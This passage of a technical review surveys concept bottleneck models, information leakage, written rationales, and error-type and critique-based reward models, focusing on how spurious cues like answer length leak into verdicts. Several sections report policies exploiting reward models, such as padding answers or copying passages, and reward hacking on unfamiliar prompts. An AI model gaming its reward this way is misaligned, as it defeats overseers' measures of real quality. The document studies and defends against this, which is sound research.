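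One of their tasks was to identify 200 species of bird in photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. To add a spurious cue, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each species had its own kind of place. Robins, for example, might always appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled which species went with which places. The table gives error rates for models trained and tested on the ordinary photographs, and for separate models trained and tested on the altered ones.

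| Model | Ordinary photographs | Shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Attributes as an auxiliary task | 16.2% | not reported |

The standard model beat every bottleneck on ordinary photographs but scored 13 to 15 points below them when the backgrounds changed. So the bottlenecks relied less on the background, although they still got about half the birds wrong. Because the figure in the last row is missing, we can't tell whether the bottleneck reduced that reliance or whether learning the attributes was enough.

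Koh and colleagues argue that the gain arises because species share attributes. Many species have black wings, and each species appears against its own background, so black wings appear against many backgrounds. A network could still memorise all of those backgrounds, but the wings themselves are easier to learn. Koh and colleagues would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have this effect.

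Flaw types are not shared across verdicts the way the bird attributes were shared across classes. Every flaw type leads to the same verdict, so a cue that correlates with that verdict also correlates with each flaw type. In the earlier example with four flaw types, where length matches the verdict 95% of the time, a short answer has a 23.75% chance of containing a factual error and a long one has a 1.25% chance, a ratio of 19 to 1. Length helps predict the other three types too. Properties such as "states a storage time" are closer to the bird attributes because they occur in both sound and flawed answers, but no f could compute a verdict from them without also knowing whether the storage time is right.

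### How a score can carry a cue

A predicted type leaks when it carries more information about the verdict than the true type does. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true type, Ĉ the model's score for it, Y the verdict, and I the mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity the other removes on average. A score can also leak information about other types.

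Suppose a reward model scores the answers in the running example for "factual error" as follows.

| Answers | Share of data | Score | Share that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a factual error | 12.5% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Other short answers | 38.1% | 0.10 | 93.4% |
| Other long answers | 49.4% | 0.02 | 3.8% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model identifies factual errors perfectly. The true factual-error label carries only 0.14 bits of information about the verdict because it leaves out the other three flaw types, while the score carries 0.75 bits. The score's extra information comes from the answer's length, which determines whether the score is 0.10 or 0.02. If f marked an answer as flawed whenever the score exceeded 0.05, it would be right 95.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a rule based on the true label. But it would also reject every short answer that is sound and accept every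 long answer that is irrelevant.

Such a gap between scores can arise without any verdict labels, because length also helps to predict each type. If f is trained independently, it receives only zeros and ones during training and can't learn what 0.10 means, whereas a sequentially trained f can. In joint training, the verdict loss also reaches g and trains it to widen the gap.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated leakage with four clusters of points on a plane, centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper or lower pair. The final labels of the four clusters are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict them. But if the concept score is σ(height), the clusters centre on scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and a flexible second stage can recover the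 label from those values. The second stage was right 85.6% of the time with raw scores and 49.5% of the time with scores rounded to 0 or 1.

Rounding prevents this kind of leakage but discards real uncertainty. On another of their datasets, points with an ambiguous concept belonged to one final class, and rounding cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. The researchers instead run the network many times with random units switched off, round each prediction, and average the results. This restored accuracy to 95.2% on that dataset while keeping it at chance on the first. In a reward model, the averages might still leak answer length if the rounded predictions vary more for short answers than for long ones.

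### Why accurate names are not enough

In the factual-error example, every flaw was named correctly, but the verdicts still depended on length. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured the same problem in trained networks. They sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the final label, then trained one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values. They recorded how much better the classifier using predicted values did, averaged this difference over every possible number of concepts, and rescaled it to give a leakage score between 0 and 1.

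On synthetic images of simple objects, a bottleneck trained on correct concept labels had an AUC of 0.99 for its concepts and a leakage score of 0.18. On photographs of celebrities, the figures were 0.75 and 0.41. When a vision-language model supplied the concept labels for the celebrity photographs, one bottleneck kept the same accuracy on the final label, but its concept AUC fell to 0.51 and its leakage rose to 0.99. Developers who have a stronger model write their flaw labels may face the same problem. High leakage is a reason to test for shortcuts, but it doesn't prove there is one, because the leakage score doesn't distinguish a spurious cue from useful information that the concept list omits.

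*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined the first stage on the same kinds of data that Koh and colleagues used. It applied integrated gradients, which divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. Espinosa Zarlenga summarises the paper as finding that high concept accuracy does not imply that the predictor uses only features of that concept.

Even rounded names can pass on a cue such as length, because the detectors' errors can depend on it. Suppose each of four type detectors raises a false alarm on 10% of short answers with no flaws and 1% of long ones, independently of the others. If the overseer rejects an answer whenever any detector names a flaw, it rejects 34% of the short flawless answers (1 − 0.9⁴) and 4% of the long ones.

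Another approach, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), restricts the connections inside the network. Designers draw a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each final class, and masks set all other connections to zero. This stops the model from using a concept for an unrelated class. It would do little for a verdict of "flawed" or "not flawed", because every flaw type has a legitimate connection to "flawed", and length could affect the verdict through any of them.

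### Is leakage always harmful?

Most researchers working on these models treat leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is necessary. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a verdict based only on an incomplete list will be inaccurate. The same applies to lists of flaw types, as in the earlier case of the invented citation.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The additional features must hold all the information about the verdict that the input contains but that is missing from the concepts, and information that belongs to a concept must stay in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage this, he adds a loss term, L_int, the verdict loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value.

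In one experiment, he kept 22 of the bird attributes. An independent bottleneck identified the species in 47.6% of the photographs. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units alongside the attributes, trained with L_int, reached 73.3% and predicted the attributes about as well as the bottleneck did. The two models also gave the attributes similar weights. Of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random seeds. Without L_int, the overlap fell to 2.0.

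Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcut learning easier and does not try to disprove it. He considers it a general problem of neural networks. His experiment therefore doesn't settle the question for reward models and safety classifiers. The 500 units might encode the missing attributes or the background, and either would help on ordinary test photographs.

Espinosa Zarlenga later co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that his two conditions are not enough. A model can meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, yet correcting its concepts can still raise the loss by any amount.

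The factual-error example shows how an accurate correction can make the verdict wrong. A short, irrelevant answer gets a factual-error score of 0.10, and f correctly classifies it as flawed. A reviewer then confirms that the answer contains no factual error and sets the score to 0. That is below the 0.05 cutoff, so f now accepts the answer. The correction removed the information about length that f had been using.

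Partial corrections matter because reviewers seldom have time to check every concept. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 slightly lowered the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

They therefore added a second term, which penalises any increase in loss from one further correction:

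L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

This lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. The remaining increases were frequent but very small. Species accuracy barely changed, at 78.2% with L_int alone and 78.1% with both terms. Harm was greater when the attributes explained less of the difference between species, and any short list of flaws could have the same problem.

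Verghese and colleagues suggest that harmful corrections may be a symptom of shortcut learning, because such corrections show that f depends on a particular pattern of scores and errors. If so, developers could test for shortcuts without having to name the cue, by correcting one flaw type at a time and counting how often the verdict gets worse. But a correction can also make the verdict worse for other reasons, such as creating a combination of flaw types that never occurred in training.

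### Reasons written after the verdict

Reward models and safety classifiers built from language models can name flaws in their written output. Some reward models write a critique before giving a score, some process reward models name the error type first, and some safety classifiers reason about the policy before deciding. The evidence on whether written reasons reduce shortcuts comes mainly from older, simpler tasks.

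Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained more than 700 models to find out. They used two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other was to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions. Both datasets include human-written reasons, such as "The family cannot simultaneously be playing in the tide and sitting down to dinner." For each model and amount of data, the researchers compared training on labels alone with training on labels and reasons, averaging results over five random seeds for the first task and ten for the second.

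To measure shortcut use on sentence pairs, they used HANS and a set of pairs that people had edited to change the correct label. They also searched the training data for words that go with a label, such as "nobody" and "sleeping" with contradiction. They then selected "easy" test pairs, where these words point to the right label, and "hard" test pairs, where they point to a wrong one. A final subset contained pairs that a classifier had got wrong when shown only the second sentence.

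The table gives the results for the larger BART model with 1,000 training examples. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they no longer matched the sentences.

| Test | Labels only | Change with reasons | Change with shuffled reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Edited pairs | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Second sentence misleads | 73.7% | +1.6 | −1.8 |
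| Hard pairs | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Gap between easy and hard | 14.7 | −2.0 | +4.2 |

The real reasons helped a little on every measure, although the change in the gap was only slightly larger than its standard error (1.9). Shuffled reasons made most results worse, so the content of the reasons mattered.

With more data, reasons tended to hurt rather than help. In the larger training sets, which went up to 100,000 examples, most models did worse on hard pairs and on pairs with a misleading second sentence, and the gap between easy and hard pairs widened. The larger BART model was an exception. Reasons lowered the T5 models' HANS scores at every data size, but they narrowed the larger T5 model's gap between easy and hard pairs from 5,000 examples upwards.

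Results on the common-sense questions were less consistent, and most gains on hard questions were no larger than their standard errors. With the full 7,598 training examples, reasons tended to hurt the smaller models and both T5 models. In both tasks, larger models usually benefited more than smaller ones in the same family.

The kind of reason also mattered. On the hard common-sense questions, the larger BART model gained 2.2 points from reasons why the right answer was right but lost 3.7 from reasons why the other options were wrong. GPT-2, in the one size the researchers tested this way, gained slightly from both kinds. Like the reasons against the wrong options, flaw labels describe what is wrong, but they describe the answer being judged rather than the alternatives to it.

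Ross and colleagues placed the reason after the verdict, because earlier work had found that order more accurate. Since the model gives its verdict first, writing the reason is an auxiliary task, with the same weakness as a separate type head.

### Reasons written before the verdict

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reversed the order and got much larger gains. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on four binary classification tasks with 1,000 examples each. They chose the examples in every training set so that a cue matched the label perfectly. When the cue was length, for instance, all the offensive posts were longer than the median and all the harmless ones were shorter. The test sets kept the cue's natural distribution.

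Training on a planted cue lowered accuracy, but writing reasons first made the average drop smaller. The difference was 15.4 points for deciding whether one sentence implies another, 9.1 for checking facts, 6.5 for recognising offensive posts, and 1.2 for choosing the more plausible of two sentences. Without a planted cue, writing reasons first raised accuracy by 0.8 points on fact checking and lowered it by 1.4 to 4.0 points on the other three tasks.

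The table shows accuracy after training with the length cue, and how strongly the model's predictions correlated with length on the test set.

| Task | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, reasons first | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plausible sentence | 91.4% | 89.4% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Fact checking | 60.4% | 80.2% | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Implication | 69.8% | 76.2% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
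| Offensive posts | 50.4% | 53.4% | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Reasons removed most of the reliance on length in fact checking, but very little of it in detecting offensive posts, the task closest to a safety classifier's, where accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because the reason the model writes for a harmless post, something like "this post does not imply anything offensive", only restates the label. The model can choose that sentence by length as easily as it can choose the verdict. In fact checking, the reason has to mention something about the claim, whichever label the claim has. Flaw labels are more like the reasons in the offensive-post task, since "no flaw found" is all there is to write about a sound answer.

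Ludan and colleagues also ran a shuffling test, giving each example a reason from another example with the same label. Across two tasks, these mismatched reasons raised accuracy by 2.9 points over training on labels alone, compared with 10.3 for matching reasons. On fact checking, the average correlation between predictions and the cue was 0.12 with mismatched reasons and 0.25 with matching ones. The 0.12 understates reliance on the cue because it includes a correlation of −0.43 for one cue, which partly cancels the positive correlations for the others. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.40 for mismatched reasons.

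People don't have to write all the reasons. Given ten human-written examples and the correct labels, GPT-3 wrote reasons for the rest of the training data. With these reasons, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on fact checking and 10.1 on implication, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human reasons.

The two studies differ in more than the order of label and reason:

| | Ross and colleagues | Ludan and colleagues |
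|---|---|---|
| Reason | After the label | Before the label |
| Model size | 140 to 774 million parameters | Up to 175 billion |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Cues | Already in the data, imperfect | Planted, perfect |

Neither group varied only the order, so we can't tell how much of the difference order explains. Model size clearly matters. The smallest GPT-3 model that Ludan and colleagues tested gained 1.8 points in accuracy from reasons, while the largest gained 6.9. The smallest also lost 13.2 points when there was no cue. The amount of data may matter too, since Ross and colleagues saw their clearest gains with little data.

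The cue's perfect correlation with the label probably matters most. If length and label never disagree in training, only the written reasons can teach the model to prefer content to length. In real data, examples where they disagree already supply some of that information. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue in the implication task, written reasons improved accuracy only when the cue's correlation with the label exceeded about 0.8. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the preference for longer answers corresponds to correlations of 0.11 to 0.26. Their reward models still became strongly biased towards length, but these correlations are far below the range where reasons helped.

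Reasons can also go in the prompt, with no training. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five language models eight solved examples, with or without reasons, and tested them on ordinary and adversarial sentence pairs. Human-written reasons raised average accuracy by 3.2 and 3.8 points for two models and lowered it by 0.5 to 2.6 points for the other three. Reasons that ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few human ones raised average accuracy for all five, by 3.3 to 7.3 points. These results show that the effect of a reason depends heavily on who writes it, though they measure accuracy rather than reliance on a cue.

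### What the architecture enforces

The designs differ in what the verdict is able to depend on.

| Design | What can affect the verdict | How length can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded types, fixed rule | The named types only | Errors in naming |
| Raw type scores, trained f | The type scores only | Errors and leakage |
| Type scores and additional units | The scores and anything in the units | Directly |
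| Reason written before the verdict | The reason and the whole answer | Directly |
| Reason written after the verdict | The whole answer | Directly |

Only the designs in the first two rows force the verdict to depend on the scores for the named flaws. Even in those designs, a score called "factual error" may not measure factual errors. When a model writes a reason before its verdict, the reason can influence the verdict, and training on such text encourages this. But the model can still decide based on length and write a reason to match.

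A developer could make the verdict depend on the named flaw by passing only the written reason to a second model that gives the verdict. Ross and colleagues note that earlier systems of this kind were less accurate than models that write the reason and the verdict together. The second model would also quickly learn that "no flaw found" means "sound", so the first model's choice of words would determine the verdict, and length could influence that choice as before.

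If an overseer writes its reason before its verdict, a developer can test whether the verdict depends on the reason by editing the reason. For example, if the overseer wrote "factual error" and then "flawed", the developer replaces "factual error" with "no flaw found", leaves the answer unchanged, and has the overseer complete the verdict again. Whether the verdict changes shows whether it depended on the named flaw. The overseer may still have chosen that flaw because of the answer's length, so the developer also has to change the length and check whether the named flaw stays the same. These tests are especially important for current reasoning models, which write far more before a verdict than the single sentences in these experiments.

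## Reward models trained on error types

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to reward a language model separately for each kind of error. The model answered ambiguous factual questions in a short paragraph, using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information.

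The researchers trained a small reward model for each kind. The relevance model judges every part of a sentence and the fact model every whole sentence, and both return +1 if they find no error and −1 if they find one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. In reinforcement learning, the total reward for an answer is

Σ over kinds k of w_k × (sum of the scores of kind k) − β × (drift from the starting model),

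with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Take an answer with two sentences of two parts each, where everything is relevant but one sentence is false. It earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for relevance, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for facts, and 0.3 times its completeness score.

This formula can itself favour longer answers, because each additional true and relevant sentence adds at least 0.8 to the total before the drift penalty. The main check on padding is the relevance model, which was right about only 69.6% of part-sentences.

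### Three error rewards against one preference reward

For comparison, the same annotators judged four answers to each question in pairs, and the researchers trained an ordinary preference model on 14,981 of these judgments. Each kind of annotation took about six minutes per question.

Annotators then examined answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained on error types made fewer errors of every kind than the one trained on preferences. The preference-trained policy's answers were more irrelevant and repetitive than those of the model it started from. On completeness, the error-type policy won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%, with the rest tied. On overall quality, which the preference model had learned to predict directly, the error-type policy won 30.5% (61 answers) and lost 24.5% (49 answers), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

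Wu and colleagues report that the completeness model was right on 70.9% of held-out comparisons and the preference model on 57.2%. This suggests that a specific question is easier to learn than a general one, although the two figures come from different tests, since they built the completeness comparisons automatically from annotators' corrections.

They trained the question-answering policy with each of the three rewards removed in turn, but not on any one reward alone. The table shows how the reward models scored the resulting answers.

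| Rewards used | Part-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| All but relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| All but facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| All but completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the fact reward, it gave short answers with invented details and became less factual than the model it started from. The policy could exploit each reward, but the other rewards limited this. Combining rewards therefore gives some protection against overoptimisation, but only for the failures that someone had listed. It also makes answer length depend on the weights. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the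 average length of test answers from 75 to 110.

### Separating type from location

Preference labels give neither the type of an error nor its location, and the new labels give both, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues, on toxic text, isolates location. It has only one type of error, and an existing toxicity classifier, Perspective, provides the reward. If P is the toxicity that Perspective assigns, the ordinary reward for a text is 1 − P(whole text), paid at the end. The finer reward pays for each sentence as it appears:

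reward for sentence j = P(first j − 1 sentences) − P(first j sentences).

If toxicity starts at zero and is 0.05, 0.60 and 0.62 after three successive sentences, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and −0.02. Their sum, −0.62, is the ordinary reward of 0.38 minus a constant of 1. The two schemes are therefore based on the same judgement of the text and differ only in where in the text they assign the reward.

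The researchers took the highest toxicity score among four continuations of each prompt and averaged these scores over all prompts. The average was 0.192 for GPT-2 before reward training, 0.130 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.081 after training with the sentence rewards. Adding only the location of the toxicity made the reduction almost 80% larger, although the researchers used different drift penalties for the two versions to keep fluency similar.

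No experiment in the study isolates the effect of error type. That would require comparing a single reward for "any error" in each sentence with the separate rewards for relevance and facts. Because location had such a large effect, the error types may have contributed little to the gains in question answering.

### How PathFinder-PRM names an error

Process reward models offer a cleaner test because they score every step of a solution, whether or not they also name the type of error. Comparing models with and without error types therefore keeps the information about where errors occur the same. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces PathFinder-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model for solutions to mathematics problems.

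It distinguishes mathematical errors from consistency errors. When solving 2x + 6 = 10, the step "so 2x = 16" is a mathematical error. If the solution has already found x = 2, a later step that begins "since x = 3" is a consistency error because it contradicts that result.

The model processes the problem and the steps so far in two passes. In the first pass, the text ends with two blanks, one for mathematics and one for consistency, and the model fills both at once, each with a plus or a minus, so that neither prediction influences the other. In the second pass, the text includes those two signs and a third blank for overall correctness. The reward is the probability the model assigns to a plus in that blank. For the step "so 2x = 16", the model might give a minus for mathematics, a plus for consistency, and a reward of 0.03.

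This is the looser kind of dependence because the second pass rereads the whole step. But the error labels enter as plain signs instead of probabilities, which rules out leakage from graded scores.

Most of the training data come from PRM800K, a dataset in which people rated each step of a solution as good, correct but unhelpful, or wrong. Pala and colleagues gave good steps a plus for mathematics, consistency and overall correctness, and gave unhelpful steps the same signs except for a minus on overall correctness. The human ratings don't record why a wrong step is wrong, so they had a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model assign the signs for these steps and discarded those in which it found no fault. They added about 55,000 solutions written by a weaker model, which the DeepSeek model also labelled. Every distinction between a mathematical and a consistency error therefore comes from a larger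 model, which introduces a confound.

### What the ablations isolate

The researchers trained two other versions for comparison. One merges the error types, so that the first pass only predicts whether the step contains an error. The other omits this pass and learns overall correctness directly.

The evaluation used three tests. ProcessBench tests whether the reward model can find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. PRMBench tests whether it can detect subtler errors, such as circular logic and contradictions. In guided search, another language model proposes eight candidates for each step, and the reward model picks one. The score is the percentage of problems solved, averaged over six problem sets.

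| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| Merged error types | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| No separate error step | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

The version with merged types is the most useful comparison because it uses the same two passes and the same solutions as the full model. The full model, which names the error types, scored 2.5 points higher than that version on ProcessBench, 0.4 higher on PRMBench and 2.9 higher in guided search. Adding an error step without types gained 2.4 points on PRMBench but nothing on the other two tests. So on ProcessBench and in guided search, the benefit appeared only when the model named the type of error.

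The guided-search gain is less reliable than it looks because almost all of it comes from the two smallest problem sets, both from American mathematics competitions. With named types, the search solved 6 of 30 problems instead of 4 in one set, and 25 of 40 instead of 21 in the other. Over the four larger sets, gains and losses cancel out.

When Pala and colleagues trained only on PRM800K, the benefit nearly disappeared. The model scored 65.2 on ProcessBench with an error step and 64.9 without one, and 65.0 and 64.4 on PRMBench. Guided search improved from 45.0 to 46.9, again mostly because of a few problems in the smallest set. Adding the weaker model's solutions raised the full model's ProcessBench score by 4.3 points, a larger gain than naming the error types produced.

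The error step also lowered PRMBench's simplicity score, which measures whether a model notices redundant steps and circular arguments. The version without an error step scored 62.1, the full model 58.9 and the merged version 56.9. With PRM800K alone, adding the error step lowered the score from 62.8 to 56.4. Redundancy and circularity are not among the named errors, so a redundant step should get a plus for both mathematics and consistency. In training, two pluses usually go with a correct step, and the second pass may have learned to approve any step that has them. If so, the labels introduced a small shortcut that makes the model more likely to miss flaws they don't cover.

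Naming the types also did not improve soundness, the part of PRMBench closest to the errors the types describe. The merged version scored 71.5 and the full model 70.8, both well above the version without an error step, which scored 65.7.

None of these tests changes a surface cue while keeping the mathematics the same. The closest is PRMBench's test of resistance to deceptive steps, on which the full model scored 69.8, the merged version 69.2 and the version without an error step 65.4. Looking for errors before scoring may have made the model more resistant to deceptive steps, but naming the errors added only 0.6 points. A direct test would measure how often adding or removing a confident "therefore" changes the model's verdict.

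### Scoring several attributes at once

Many reward models learn graded scores for several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, instead of error types. For an answer with annotated scores s_1 to s_K, training minimises the squared error

Σ_k (predicted score k − s_k)².

A low correctness score resembles the label "factual error", but it also indicates how serious the problem is. A verbosity score often measures the spurious cue itself.

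To choose between answers, the system has to combine the scores into one number, either by averaging them or by learning how to weigh them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes ArmoRM, an example of learned weighting. ArmoRM first learns the attribute scores, then trains a separate gating layer on preference comparisons to combine them.

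*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds attribute prediction as a second training task. Its reward model, SMORM, learns an overall score from comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry pairwise loss, and a second output layer predicts the attribute scores. The comparisons and attribute scores can come from different datasets. After training, a developer can use either output or their average.

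Their argument is that a policy can raise a single score by exploiting one weakness, but has to improve on several fronts to raise several scores. They support it with a theorem. If the attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with the overall score, then for every answer

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε,

where c depends on how strongly the two are related and ε on the features of the shared body. A high overall score would thus guarantee reasonable attribute scores, even if nobody looks at them.

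The theorem gives limited protection against shortcuts because both sides of the inequality are predictions by the same network. If both outputs reward length, a padded answer scores highly on both and satisfies the inequality. The guarantee is also weak when ε is large.

A second theorem states that joint training makes both outputs more accurate, because more labels make the estimate of the shared body more precise. The proof shows that random error shrinks but assumes systematic error is negligible, so it doesn't cover shortcuts, which are systematic errors.

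### Reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts

The same paper's experiments bear more directly on robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on one collection of comparisons, then optimised a policy against them on prompts from another collection. They kept attribute scores only for examples that were also in the comparison data, so the attributes added labels but no new texts. They used a larger reward model, trained on the second collection, as the "gold" judge of real quality.

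They tried both reinforcement learning and choosing the best of up to 405 sampled answers. Several existing methods failed in at least one of these settings:

- A reward model that also learned to generate text, as a form of regularisation, led to falling gold scores as the number of sampled answers grew.
- A reward model with a separate output for length led to falling gold scores in reinforcement learning.
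- When the researchers trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores, the gold score rose steadily in reinforcement learning. With sampled answers, however, the pair did worse than the preference model alone.

With SMORM, the gold score kept rising in both settings. SMORM did about as well when the researchers used only its overall score, so training on the attributes had improved that score through the shared backbone, as the auxiliary-task version of the hypothesis predicts. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, the ordinary reward model no longer showed clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, but SMORM still did better.

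The judge used for these curves is also a reward model trained on comparisons, so it may favour length or formatting too. A rising gold score therefore means the policy didn't exploit the differences between the two reward models, but the policy could still have exploited a bias they share. The experiment also lacks a version with shuffled attribute scores.

Results on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, also hint at a benefit from attribute scores. Its Chat Hard subset includes many superficially attractive wrong answers. Adding attribute scores raised accuracy on this subset by 1.6 to 8.4 points in all six comparisons with a plain preference model. The largest gains came from experiments where the attribute data also added new texts. In one comparison, both kinds of label came from the same dataset, with preference labels made by aggregating its attribute scores. Accuracy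 there rose 2.7 points, from 40.7% to 43.4%, so the model still preferred the wrong answer more often than not. The tables don't report variation between training runs.

Coarse comparison labels improved attribute scoring more than fine labels improved comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on 20,000 human-scored answers reached 52.0% on RM-Bench, barely above chance. Joint training with 40,000 comparisons raised the accuracy of its attribute scores to 64.4%, so fine labels from a small dataset were a poor substitute for coarse labels.

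### When attribute scores move together

If annotators who like an answer give it high marks for everything, five attribute scores are close to one score recorded five times. Suppose each score is

s_k = q + ℓ + e_k,

where q is the answer's real quality, ℓ is a bonus that annotators unknowingly give to long answers, and e_k is random error that differs between attributes. Let the variances be 1 for q, 0.25 for ℓ and 1 for e_k, with the three independent of one another. Any two attribute scores then have a correlation of 1.25/2.25, or 0.56.

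Averaging five scores cuts the variance of the random error from 1 to 0.2, which should raise accuracy. But the length bonus stays the same, so length's share of the variance rises from 11% in a single score (0.25/2.25) to 17% in the average (0.25/1.45). A reward model trained on more scores of this kind would learn about quality and length equally well.

Attribute names can add information only through the differences between scores. In the chicken example, a careful annotator might give 5 for coherence and 1 for correctness. That gap identifies the flaw, and a preference for length can't explain it, because length would have raised both scores. An annotator who gives 2 for everything has rated the response poorly without identifying the type of flaw.

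The theory in SMORM relies mostly on the less interesting kind of information. In the proof, an attribute helps the overall score most when both depend on the shared body in the same way, and so the attribute acts as another measurement of overall quality. In contrast, Wu and colleagues' error rewards for relevance and completeness often moved in opposite directions, so neither could replace the other.

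A developer can check this with one more training run where the additional output predicts only the average of the attribute scores. If that version resists reward hacking equally well, the benefit came from the graded scores rather than from naming the attributes.

### Writing a critique before the score

In a written critique, annotators can describe any flaw, including one missing from a fixed list of error types. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critique-based reward model for answers about images and videos. More than 50 annotators scored and ranked answers and wrote their reasons. The reasons were terse, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them without adding new claims.

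One of the model's output layers generates a critique, and another uses the question, the answer and the critique to produce a score. The scoring layer is trained with critiques based on the human reasons, but in use it receives the model's own critiques. The table shows how often different versions of the model preferred the better answer in 170 test pairs.

| Version | All pairs | Long answers | Short answers | Safety |
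|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75% | 70% | 79% | 69% |
| Critiques learned from human reasons | 79% | 92% | 68% | 69% |
| Critiques learned from expanded reasons | 85% | 100% | 71% | 66% |
| Human reasons supplied during the test | 93% | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Critiques helped a great deal with judging long answers, where there is more to examine, but critiques written by the model itself made judgements of short answers worse. Critiques did not help at all with safety, even when people wrote them, though this result is only a tentative warning because the safety part apparently has just six questions.

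The last row shows that the model can use a reliable critique. A human reason such as "this answer misreads the chart" practically states the verdict, and the scoring layer only has to pick it up. The row therefore doesn't establish that the model would judge well if it had to reason its way to a critique, or that better critiques would solve most of the remaining errors. These tests measure accuracy and don't vary length or style separately from content.

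### Whether critiques match human reasons

A reward model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, regardless of the critique it writes. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the right choice therefore also rewards many bad critiques. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also grading the critique.

They had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with critiques written by people. From these, a helper model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's grade is

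q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that makes three of five points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong has a grade of 6/9, or 0.67. The reward is 0 for a wrong choice and 1 + λq for a right one, where q is the critique's grade and λ sets how much it counts. This keeps the model from earning reward for a plausible critique alone. When every attempt at a comparison fails, the model sees which points it missed and tries again, without being told the right choice. Both helpers are needed only in training.

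A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 70.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for one that learned only from right and wrong choices. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 69.2% and 65.9%. Training the smaller model only to imitate the human critiques lowered its score from 62.9% to 61.4%.

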